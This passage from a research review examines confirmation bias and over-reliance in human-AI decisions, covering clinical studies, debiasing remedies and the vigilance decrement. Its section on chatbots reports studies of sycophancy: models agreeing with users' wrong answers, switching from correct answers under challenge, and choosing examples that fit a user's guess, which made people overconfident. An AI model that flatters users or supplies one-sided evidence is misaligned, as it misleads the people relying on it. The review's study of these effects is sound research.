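Rosenbacke sorts the errors into three types. In a true conflict error, the physician is wrong and rejects the AI's correct advice. In a false conflict error, the physician is right but switches to the AI's wrong answer. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong from the start. False confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. In these cases, physicians seemed to trust the AI blindly. Rosenbacke attributes this to confirmation bias because they stopped looking for further information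 once the AI agreed with them.

The two-thirds figure does not show bias on its own. In the example of 100 yes/no questions, the operator and the AI were both wrong in 8 cases. An operator who adopted 12 of the AI's 17 correct answers and kept 4 of their own 7 made 16 errors, so false confirmation accounted for half of them. An operator who settled every disagreement correctly would make only the 8 shared errors, and false confirmation would account for all of them. This share of errors therefore rises as a team gets better at handling disagreement. It also depends on how many cases are hard for both partners, which depends on the cases the experimenter chooses.

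The interviews are more relevant because they concern how the physicians searched for evidence. But stopping after an AI agrees can be a sensible use of time if agreement usually means that the diagnosis is right. To demonstrate bias, Rosenbacke would need to show that a further check was quick and likely enough to find an error. Eleven physicians are also too few to settle the question.

Rosenbacke also reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians. The AI helped them correct some of their errors, but they also abandoned correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of the improvement. This problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians. The result counts against the simple account that experts favour whatever agrees with them, since these experts gave up correct answers to follow advice that contradicted them.

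The researchers who collected the data agreed, in a published reply to this reanalysis, that the three types of error matter. They added a fourth, in which the clinician and the AI are both right but the clinician then switches to a wrong diagnosis. This happened in 3.9% of cases, and the researchers suggested that unrealistic explanations from the AI might be the cause. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of a system for lung cancer, uses the same four types.

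False confirmation also matters to a dispute over whether an AI can give a second medical opinion. As Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee (2024) explain in *The AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI's opinion as the second one unless it differed significantly from the physician's, while Jongsma and Sand would ask a second human whether or not the AI agreed. In the 100-case example, Kempt and Nagel's rule would bring in another person for the 24 disagreements but for none of the 8 false confirmations. Jongsma and Sand's rule would give someone a chance to catch those 8, but it would require 76 more reviews, 68 of them for answers that were already right. The extra reviews might be worthwhile for suspected cancer but wasteful for a minor rash.

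### When people follow advice that contradicts them

Other experiments have found people too willing to give up their own view. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, so the doctors must have abandoned a correct diagnosis in at least 24% of these cases. Their confidence still rose by 5.7 points.

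*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes a similar effect on chest X-rays. The experimenters had the AI mark eight X-rays that showed no disease as abnormal. Radiologists gave false alarms on 51.4% of these without the AI and on 80.5 to 86.0% with it, depending on how the experimenters presented its results. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only eight X-rays, but the increase is large.

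Confirmation bias could still be present in these results, because a doctor might follow advice that contradicts their view too often and still follow advice that supports it more. But the results rule out the idea that professionals generally dismiss an AI that contradicts them. The evidence in the other direction includes Campagner and colleagues' four datasets, in which clinicians adopted the AI's answer at most 41% of the time when only the AI was right. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an experiment with 50 head CT cases, gives a similar conclusion in its title.

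Differences in people's initial confidence may explain the mixed results. General practitioners are not skin specialists and may have had little confidence in their first diagnosis. But the melanoma reanalysis fits this explanation badly, because the most experienced clinicians in it were the most likely to give up correct answers. Having people answer before they see the advice also does not seem to be enough, since the general practitioners did so and still switched.

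### Chatbots that agree with their users

An AI system is sycophantic if it tends to agree with the user's stated or implied belief at the expense of accuracy. Its answer then depends on the user's, so when the two agree, they have not reached the same judgment independently.

Batista and Griffiths summarise several attempts to measure how readily large language models, the technology behind chatbots, defer to users. Wang and colleagues (2025) added a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions, where X was wrong. Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to medical and mathematical questions, and in 14.7% of cases the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Both studies tested particular models with prompts designed to provoke these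 errors, so the figures are not estimates of how often a current chatbot misleads its users.

Part of the cause may be that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, yet considered the sycophantic models less biased.

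### Why a fair-minded person can be misled

Evidence chosen to fit the user's hypothesis is harder to recognise than outright agreement. Batista and Griffiths imagine an ideal reasoner who has seen some initial evidence and assigns a probability to each hypothesis that could explain it. The reasoner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, tells it to the chatbot, and receives a new example. The reasoner then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the example would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

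If the chatbot ignores what the person said and draws its examples from the real world, the person gradually approaches the truth. False hypotheses fit real examples less well on average than the true one, and these differences add up over many examples. The result changes if the chatbot draws its examples from the hypothesis the person named.

Suppose the true rule for a set of three numbers is "any even numbers", and the only other candidate is "even numbers that go up in twos". A hundred people have seen 2, 4, 6 and consider the two rules equally likely. For simplicity, suppose one in five sets drawn from the true rule goes up in twos.

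Fifty people tell the chatbot the narrow rule, "up in twos", and it shows each of them a set that goes up in twos. Such a set is five times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true rule, so their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 83%. The other fifty say the true rule, "any even numbers". Ten of them happen to get a set that goes up in twos, and they also become 83% confident in the narrow rule. The other forty see a set that breaks the narrow rule and correctly reject that rule. Sixty people are now 83% confident in the narrow rule and forty have no confidence in it, so average confidence in it is still 50%. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses and drawn every set from the true rule, the average would have fallen to 17%.

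The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let *h* be any hypothesis, *d*₀ the initial evidence and *d*₁ the new example. Before the exchange, the person expects to see *d*₁ with probability *p*(*d*₁ | *d*₀), which is the average of its probability under each hypothesis, weighted by how much the person believes each one. Bayes' rule divides by this quantity:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) ÷ *p*(*d*₁ | *d*₀).

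A chatbot that draws its example from the named hypothesis produces *d*₁ with probability *p*(*d*₁ | *d*₀), because the person names each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. The average belief in *h* after the exchange is the right-hand side multiplied by that probability and summed over all possible examples. The two copies of *p*(*d*₁ | *d*₀) cancel and the probabilities of the examples under *h* add up to 1. This leaves *p*(*h* | *d*₀), so the average belief is the same as before the exchange.

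Individuals' confidence does change, however. Someone who keeps naming the narrow rule in the example goes from 50% confidence in it to 83%, then 96%, then 99%. After enough exchanges, about half of the hundred people become practically certain of the wrong rule and half of the right one, the same split as if each had tossed a coin at the start.

The person in this argument makes one mistake, treating the examples as a fair sample of the world. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose the examples would learn nothing from seeing that they fit the hypothesis, and would stay at 50%. The argument therefore depends on a false belief about the source, but not on confirmation bias. In practice, the harm depends on how well users understand how a chatbot chooses the examples they ask for.

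### The number task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's number task. Wason's students had proposed their own sets of numbers, but in this version a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied them, so any lack of informative examples would come from the chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their hypothesis about the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first set was always 2, 4, 6.

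Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned participants to chatbots with different instructions. One chatbot chose sets that fitted both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". Another chose sets that broke the hypothesis but fitted the rule, such as 2, 8, 14. A third took sets from a prepared list of random even numbers. The fourth, the default chatbot, ran the game without instructions on choosing sets.

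| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The clearest result is that participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), though Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison. People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw random examples lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because about 70% of them had not found the rule.

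The evidence is weaker for Batista and Griffiths's central prediction about discovery, that people would find the rule less often with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. The rates, 8.4% and 14.1%, were in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143). People using the default chatbot found the rule less often than those using the disconfirming one, by 8.2 points, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). The matching two-sided interval just includes zero.

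The results for confidence are much stronger. Confidence rose 9.5 points among participants who received confirming examples and fell 20.6 points among those who received disconfirming ones. The gap was almost as wide among people who never found the rule. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that selected examples make people overconfident, but less certain evidence that they prevent discovery.

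Random examples may have worked better than disconfirming ones because each ruled out more hypotheses. The set 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases by equal steps", so a participant could change the hypothesis slightly and carry on. A random set such as 18, 4, 10 rules out both of these hypotheses as well as "increasing numbers".

More participants left early in the random condition, where 16.1% were missing final confidence ratings, than in the confirming condition, where 1.8% were. If those who left were the most confused, the random examples would look more helpful than they were, but this can't explain the main result. Even if 16.1% of the random group had left without giving a final hypothesis and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would drop only from 29.5% to about 25%. To reduce the imbalance, Batista and Griffiths departed from their registered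 plan and recovered partial answers where they could, instead of excluding everyone with incomplete data.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm. This is reasonable for confidence, but the evidence is weaker for discovery. Their test counted two conditions as equivalent if the discovery rates differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is a generous margin when the rates are 8.4% and 5.9%. Similar outcomes may also have different causes. Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why a chatbot might favour examples that fit the user's stated belief, including training on human ratings and a tendency to keep the conversation consistent with that belief. But a chatbot that has just shown 2, 4, 6 might also continue with 8, 10, 12 because that is the obvious next set, whatever the participant has guessed. To rule this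 out, an experimenter could check whether the chatbot's sets change when participants state different hypotheses.

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but none on how to choose examples. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the default chatbot. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, that is a difference of about six people. The study found no sign that praise made discovery harder. A user who watches for flattery could therefore miss the more serious problem of one-sided evidence in a neutral tone.

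The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake. People hold political or medical beliefs more firmly than a guess about three numbers, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect could be weaker or stronger for those beliefs.

### Blame when several AI systems advise

A person with several AI advisers must also work out which of them was at fault when a decision turns out badly. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. Twenty-six players each completed six games, commanding five aircraft that they could send to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. One AI advised on defence and another on attack. In each game, players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. A leaderboard showed both sides' scores during play, and the final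 score appeared at the end.

The defence adviser was more harmful than the attack adviser. Players scored best when they sent out defensive aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, but the timing of attacks affected the score less. A player who had lost would therefore usually have gained most by not following the defence adviser.

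Many players changed the timing of their attacks instead. Players who kept the same defensive strategy from one game to the next often switched from early to late attacks after a bad game, but did so much less often after a good one. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, meaning that players blamed the wrong adviser and corrected the wrong decision.

Players may instead have delayed attacks because they correctly blamed their losses on a weak defence. All five aircraft came from one pool, so delaying an attack kept more of them in reserve for defence, and Parakh and Feigh suggest that players linked their losses to insufficient defence. After each game, they asked players how far they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely wrong suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. Those answers could show whether confirmation bias played a part, for example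 if players who already preferred the defence adviser were the ones who blamed the other adviser after a loss. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these games and did not prove that it was optimal.

Any such preference would be hard to correct, because the scores reflected a series of decisions on which both advisers had given advice, which made them weak evidence about either adviser. But the game had no version with one adviser or with feedback on each decision, so the experiment cannot show how much the second adviser or the lack of such feedback contributed to the players' mistakes.

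## Tested remedies for confirmation bias

Most experimenters who have tried to improve AI-assisted decisions have measured how often people follow wrong advice. A remedy that reduces this over-reliance may have no effect on confirmation bias, or may worsen it by giving people another reason to dismiss an AI that contradicts them.

The example of 100 yes/no questions shows how a remedy can reduce over-reliance and still lower the score. An operator who follows the AI in all 24 disagreements scores 85 and accepts all 15 of its wrong answers. Suppose a remedy makes the operator keep their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random. On average, the operator avoids 3.5 of the AI's errors but rejects 8.5 of its correct answers. Over-reliance falls from 100% to 77%, but the score also falls, from 85 to 80.

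*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Most remedies below belong to the first group. Developers can also change the evidence the AI supplies, as Batista and Griffiths did when they gave people random examples in the number task.

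### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

People who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it and then look for features that fit it. *Do as AI say* offers this as an explanation for why physicians failed to reject wrong diagnostic advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved towards an AI's estimates whether or not this improved their own. If people must answer before seeing the AI's answer, the team has one judgment that the AI has not influenced and can see every disagreement, but people then have an answer to defend.

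In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's conclusions to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's conclusions from the start. The other group recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's conclusions, and could then revise their diagnoses.

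The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI differed. They rated its advice as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first did not lengthen the task.

Radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start gained only a little from following it more, because they adopted its errors too, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. The order made almost no difference for critical or life-threatening findings. The experiment split 19 people between two groups, which was too few to measure small differences in accuracy well.

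Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice seems to work better when the advice is bad. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examines a procedure common in public agencies, in which officials see an algorithm's assessment and then confirm or change it. Officials in Catalonia use such a system, RisCanvi, to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend.

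Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three mock criminal cases. A fictitious AI gave assessments that matched the witness testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy less when people gave their own judgment before seeing it. But the testimony in each case pointed to one verdict, so correct advice had little to add. The experiment therefore can't show how much good advice people would ignore after judging first.

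Other results are also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found no difference, and an experiment by Green and Chen in which making an initial prediction slightly improved accuracy. Having someone judge before seeing the AI's advice makes sense when they are the better judge or when a third person settles disagreements. It is a doubtful remedy for confirmation bias, since the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' four unsuccessful datasets also answered first and then ignored most of the AI's useful corrections.

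### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think before they continue. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two plain designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of the two added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs delayed the suggestion and explanation. One showed them only when the participant asked, another only after the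 participant had answered, and the third only after a 30-second wait.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row can be calculated from the first two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. It suggests that forcing lowered people's scores by about 5 percentage points on the questions where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the smaller number where it was wrong. Forcing therefore reduced over-reliance without improving decisions overall. Even with forcing, people did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI.

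The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others, but only on the complete task, which included choosing a replacement. When the AI was wrong, these people improved from 2% to 11% on that task, while the rest went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by about the same amount at identifying the ingredient alone.

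### Considering the opposite

Some forcing steps require people to answer a specific question. In the "consider the opposite" technique, people think of reasons their current answer might be wrong, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Doctors do something similar when they must name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

In a human-AI team, a question meant to reduce confirmation bias has to challenge the person's own answer. If a hospital instead asks a pharmacist why the software might be wrong, it may only help her dismiss a correct warning. A question meant to reduce automation bias does have to challenge the software's answer.

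Experiments with AI have mostly tested the second kind. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan's steps. A second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

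Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question, but it was significantly lower only than with the "what if" question, which had the highest rate. Neither question differed significantly from no question. Ghosh and colleagues still conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. Participants did not report more effort when asked the questions, and they thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

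A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the odds of a correct review were 0.45 times as high for people who answered the assumptions question as for people who answered no question. But this analysis also shows people reviewing the faulty drafts more accurately than the sound ones, and the raw results show the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues may have reversed the codes for correct and incorrect reviews. If so, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of a correct review, and the evidence for it is stronger than the simple comparisons suggest.

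They also credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong. But none of the three forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues reported included that step, so the evidence for considering the opposite with AI is weaker than readers of the later paper would think. The participants in the writing tasks also had no answer of their own to defend, so we can learn little about confirmation bias from the experiment.

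### Showing the evidence for and against each answer

An AI can also leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which people choose a hypothesis to examine and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not identify the best one. People who favour one answer then also see the evidence against it.

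Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, it is

weight = log [*p*(*x* | *h*) ÷ *p*(*x* | not *h*)].

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace but only 20% of other houses do, a fireplace is three times as likely in an expensive house, and its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, however well it fits the idea of an expensive house. The measure therefore corrects the mistake Snyder and Swann's participants made when they chose questions that introverts and extroverts answer alike. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, their weights can be added.

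In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and the AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. A second saw that evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices without a prediction. Participants gave a probability for each price. Le and colleagues scored these answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what was true, so lower scores are better.

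| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

Hiding the AI's prediction made people agree with fewer of its errors, but those who saw evidence about only one price also rejected many more of its correct answers, and their scores did not improve. People who saw evidence about every price avoided just as many errors, rejected fewer correct answers, and took no longer than the others. This is one of the few experiments in which a remedy improved decisions as well as lowering agreement with the AI.

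The improvement probably depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the usual recommendation, the full display reduced agreement by 20.6 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 6.6 points when it was right. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, and suppose that these two differences stay the same for other values of *q*. Even if every person who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price, the display would produce more correct answers only if

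20.6 × (1 − *q*) > 6.6 × *q*,

which means that *q* must be below about 76%. With three prices to choose from, some of those people would choose the other wrong price, so the true limit is lower. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, and few organisations would buy one that poor.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. People who could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, the version closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average Brier score of the five groups, at 0.230. The average was 0.200 for people without any help, 0.185 for those who saw only the evidence on both sides, and 0.173 for those who saw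 only the AI's recommendation. None of these differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.154).

The evidence displays added 10 to 16 seconds to a decision that otherwise took about 41 seconds, but people did not report more mental effort. Of the people who had buttons for opening the evidence, about 63% opened both sides in every round, and the rest skipped some of it.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, or 75%, and the calculation above predicts that the benefit would disappear at almost exactly that accuracy, even under generous assumptions. Scores based on four cases per person are also noisy, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm.

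A full display can't correct misleading evidence. Le and colleagues ran a smaller study in which 95 people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw the full display chose medium, but the actual price was high.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts use a paper version of the same idea, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit every explanation don't help to choose between them, so the analyst sets them aside. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, whereas a person with confirmation bias would prefer the one with the most evidence for it.

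The matrix makes it harder to forget an alternative, but counting the marks can give the wrong answer. Suppose explanations A and B are equally likely at first. Two reports are each 1.5 times as likely if B is true, and a third is nine times as likely if A is true. The count favours B because two reports count against A and only one counts against B. But if the reports are independent, the odds are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, in favour of A. The weight of evidence gives the right answer because it includes the strength of each report. Analysts also fill in the marks themselves, so a biased reading of the evidence can still affect the matrix.

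Trials of the method have had mixed results, and most have involved people working without AI. An AI could suggest explanations the analyst has missed or fill in a second matrix for comparison. But a sycophantic system that had already seen the analyst's preferred explanation might fill in the matrix to match it.

### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever a group is about to decide. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people often play this role badly because they struggle to argue for things they don't believe. A language model doesn't have this difficulty, and it has no working relationships to protect. In an experiment the paper describes, groups predicted risks while a language model challenged their conclusions. The groups examined the information more carefully, but their decisions improved only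 under some conditions.

Recent designs show how much the model's instructions matter. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose between job applicants. The model identifies the group's favourite, picks a rival and gives reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts about the applicants or claim that one quality matters more than another.

These limits matter because an adviser that always objects is equally likely to object whether the group is right or wrong, so its objection gives no information. The same is true of agreement from an adviser that always agrees. A group should therefore change its mind only because of facts the model raises. If the group treats the objection itself as a warning, it will abandon good decisions along with bad ones.

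Real dissent is informative because people are more likely to object when they know of a problem. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a design that uses this. Junior employees send anonymous comments about who should be promoted, and the model presents their points to the group as its own. This protects the junior employees, but the rest of the group can't tell that the objection comes from colleagues who may have seen the candidates at work. In another task, choosing a supplier, the model plays an ordinary devil's advocate, first agreeing with the group and then asking questions about the favourite.

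Objections are also hard to time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that current systems cannot fully follow the dynamics of a live discussion. If a system objects too early, there is no consensus to test, and if it objects too late, it may only irritate people who have already made up their minds.

### Assistants with opposed biases

A single assistant that shares its user's politics may reinforce the user's errors, while a neutral one may give the user little reason to think. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes randomised trials of a different approach, in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different political leanings.

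People who worked with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed the user's. This fits the idea that disagreement makes people examine evidence they would otherwise accept.

However, participants underestimated how much the partisan assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. People who can choose their assistant may therefore reject the one that helps them more. When participants had two assistants, with biases on either side of their own view, they judged the value of the help accurately.

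The two-assistant design suits political questions, which have recognisable opposing sides. It is harder to apply to X-rays, where no such sides exist. A developer could build one assistant that tends to report fractures and another that tends to miss them, but a doctor would then have to decide between them on every difficult image. A partisan assistant could also persuade its users of something false. People who shared the assistant's politics gained less from it, which suggests that it is least useful to the people most likely to choose it.

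### Training people in advance

Debiasing training uses courses, simulations or games to teach people about errors such as confirmation bias before they face a decision. It doesn't lengthen each decision, but people must remember the lesson and recognise when it applies. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of clinical diagnosis in which interventions during the decision improved accuracy more than education did. Those studies concern medical decisions in general, so they do not show how well training would work for people with an AI adviser.

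The content of the training also matters. Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that a course that simply told people to look for cases that contradict their hypothesis would often make their search worse. For work with AI, general warnings about bias do not replace practice with feedback, which Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments.

### How the remedies compare

Of these remedies, displaying all the evidence and using opposed assistants have the most direct support for improving decisions, although a second experiment found no benefit from the display. Forcing and judging first have clearer effects on how often people agree with the AI than on how accurate their decisions are.

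| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing advice | With AI: 19 radiologists (Fogliato and colleagues) and 150 laypeople (Agudo and colleagues) | Less harm from wrong advice, but less use of correct advice | No extra time for the radiologists; they rarely revised their first view |
| Cognitive forcing | With AI: 199 people (Buçinca and colleagues) | Followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64%; no overall gain in accuracy | People found the system more complex |
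| Questioning assumptions or asking "what if" | With AI: 214 people (Ghosh and colleagues) | Assumptions question beat "what if"; advantage over no question uncertain | No increase in reported effort |
| Evidence for and against every answer | With AI: 302 people (Le and colleagues) and 375 people (Kornowicz) | Better decisions in the first experiment, no significant change in the second | No extra time in the first; 10 to 16 seconds per case in the second |
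| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | Mostly without AI | Mixed | Time to build the matrix |
| AI devil's advocate | With AI, in groups predicting risks | Better decisions under some conditions | Interrupts discussion; may unsettle correct decisions |
| Opposed-bias assistants | With AI: 2,500 people | Better performance than with neutral assistants | People undervalue a single biased assistant |
| Debiasing training | Clinical diagnosis, without a test of AI advice | Smaller gains than from steps at the moment of decision | Time before the work begins; people must remember to apply it |

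## What the vigilance decrement is and what causes it

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals as they spend longer on a monitoring task. The signal might be a weapon in an X-rayed suitcase or a fault in an automated process. The decrement makes people less likely to notice or report evidence at all, whereas confirmation bias distorts how they treat evidence they have noticed. Most of what psychologists know about the decrement comes from studies of people working alone on simple laboratory tasks.

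### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He built a device like a clock with a blank face. A black pointer moved around it in small, equal steps, about one a second. Rarely, and at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump. Participants watched for two hours and reported each double jump they saw.

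Mackworth published the results in 1948. According to another National Academies report, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more slowly over the remaining hour and a half. Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces three sets of results from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

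Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Since people improved after a telephone call, they must still have been able to see the pointer jump. The failure of urging suggests that people can't keep watching well simply by deciding to.

### How to tell reluctance from inability

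A falling detection rate has at least two possible causes. The observer may have become less able to tell signals apart from everything else, or less willing to report doubtful ones. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance, using false alarms to distinguish between the two causes.

Suppose an inspector watches bottles on a conveyor belt and presses a button when one has a hairline crack. Pressing for a cracked bottle is a hit, and pressing for an uncracked one is a false alarm. Cracked bottles give the inspector a stronger impression of being cracked on average, but reflections and scratches make some uncracked bottles look cracked. The theory assumes that the strength of the impression follows a bell curve for uncracked bottles and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for cracked ones. The inspector presses the button whenever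 the impression is stronger than some cutoff.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is how far the cutoff lies above the point midway between the centres, so a higher *c* means that the inspector demands more evidence before pressing. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

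d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The table shows an inspector at the start of a shift and two ways the same inspector might do worse later.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if more reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
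| Later, if less able | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The inspector misses 31% of the cracks in both later cases. If the inspector has become more reluctant to report cracks, false alarms also fall and d′ stays the same. If the inspector has become less able to detect cracks, false alarms don't change and d′ falls, but *c* still rises to 0.25 because the midpoint between the curves has moved down while the cutoff has not moved. A small rise in *c* is therefore not proof of greater caution if d′ has also fallen.

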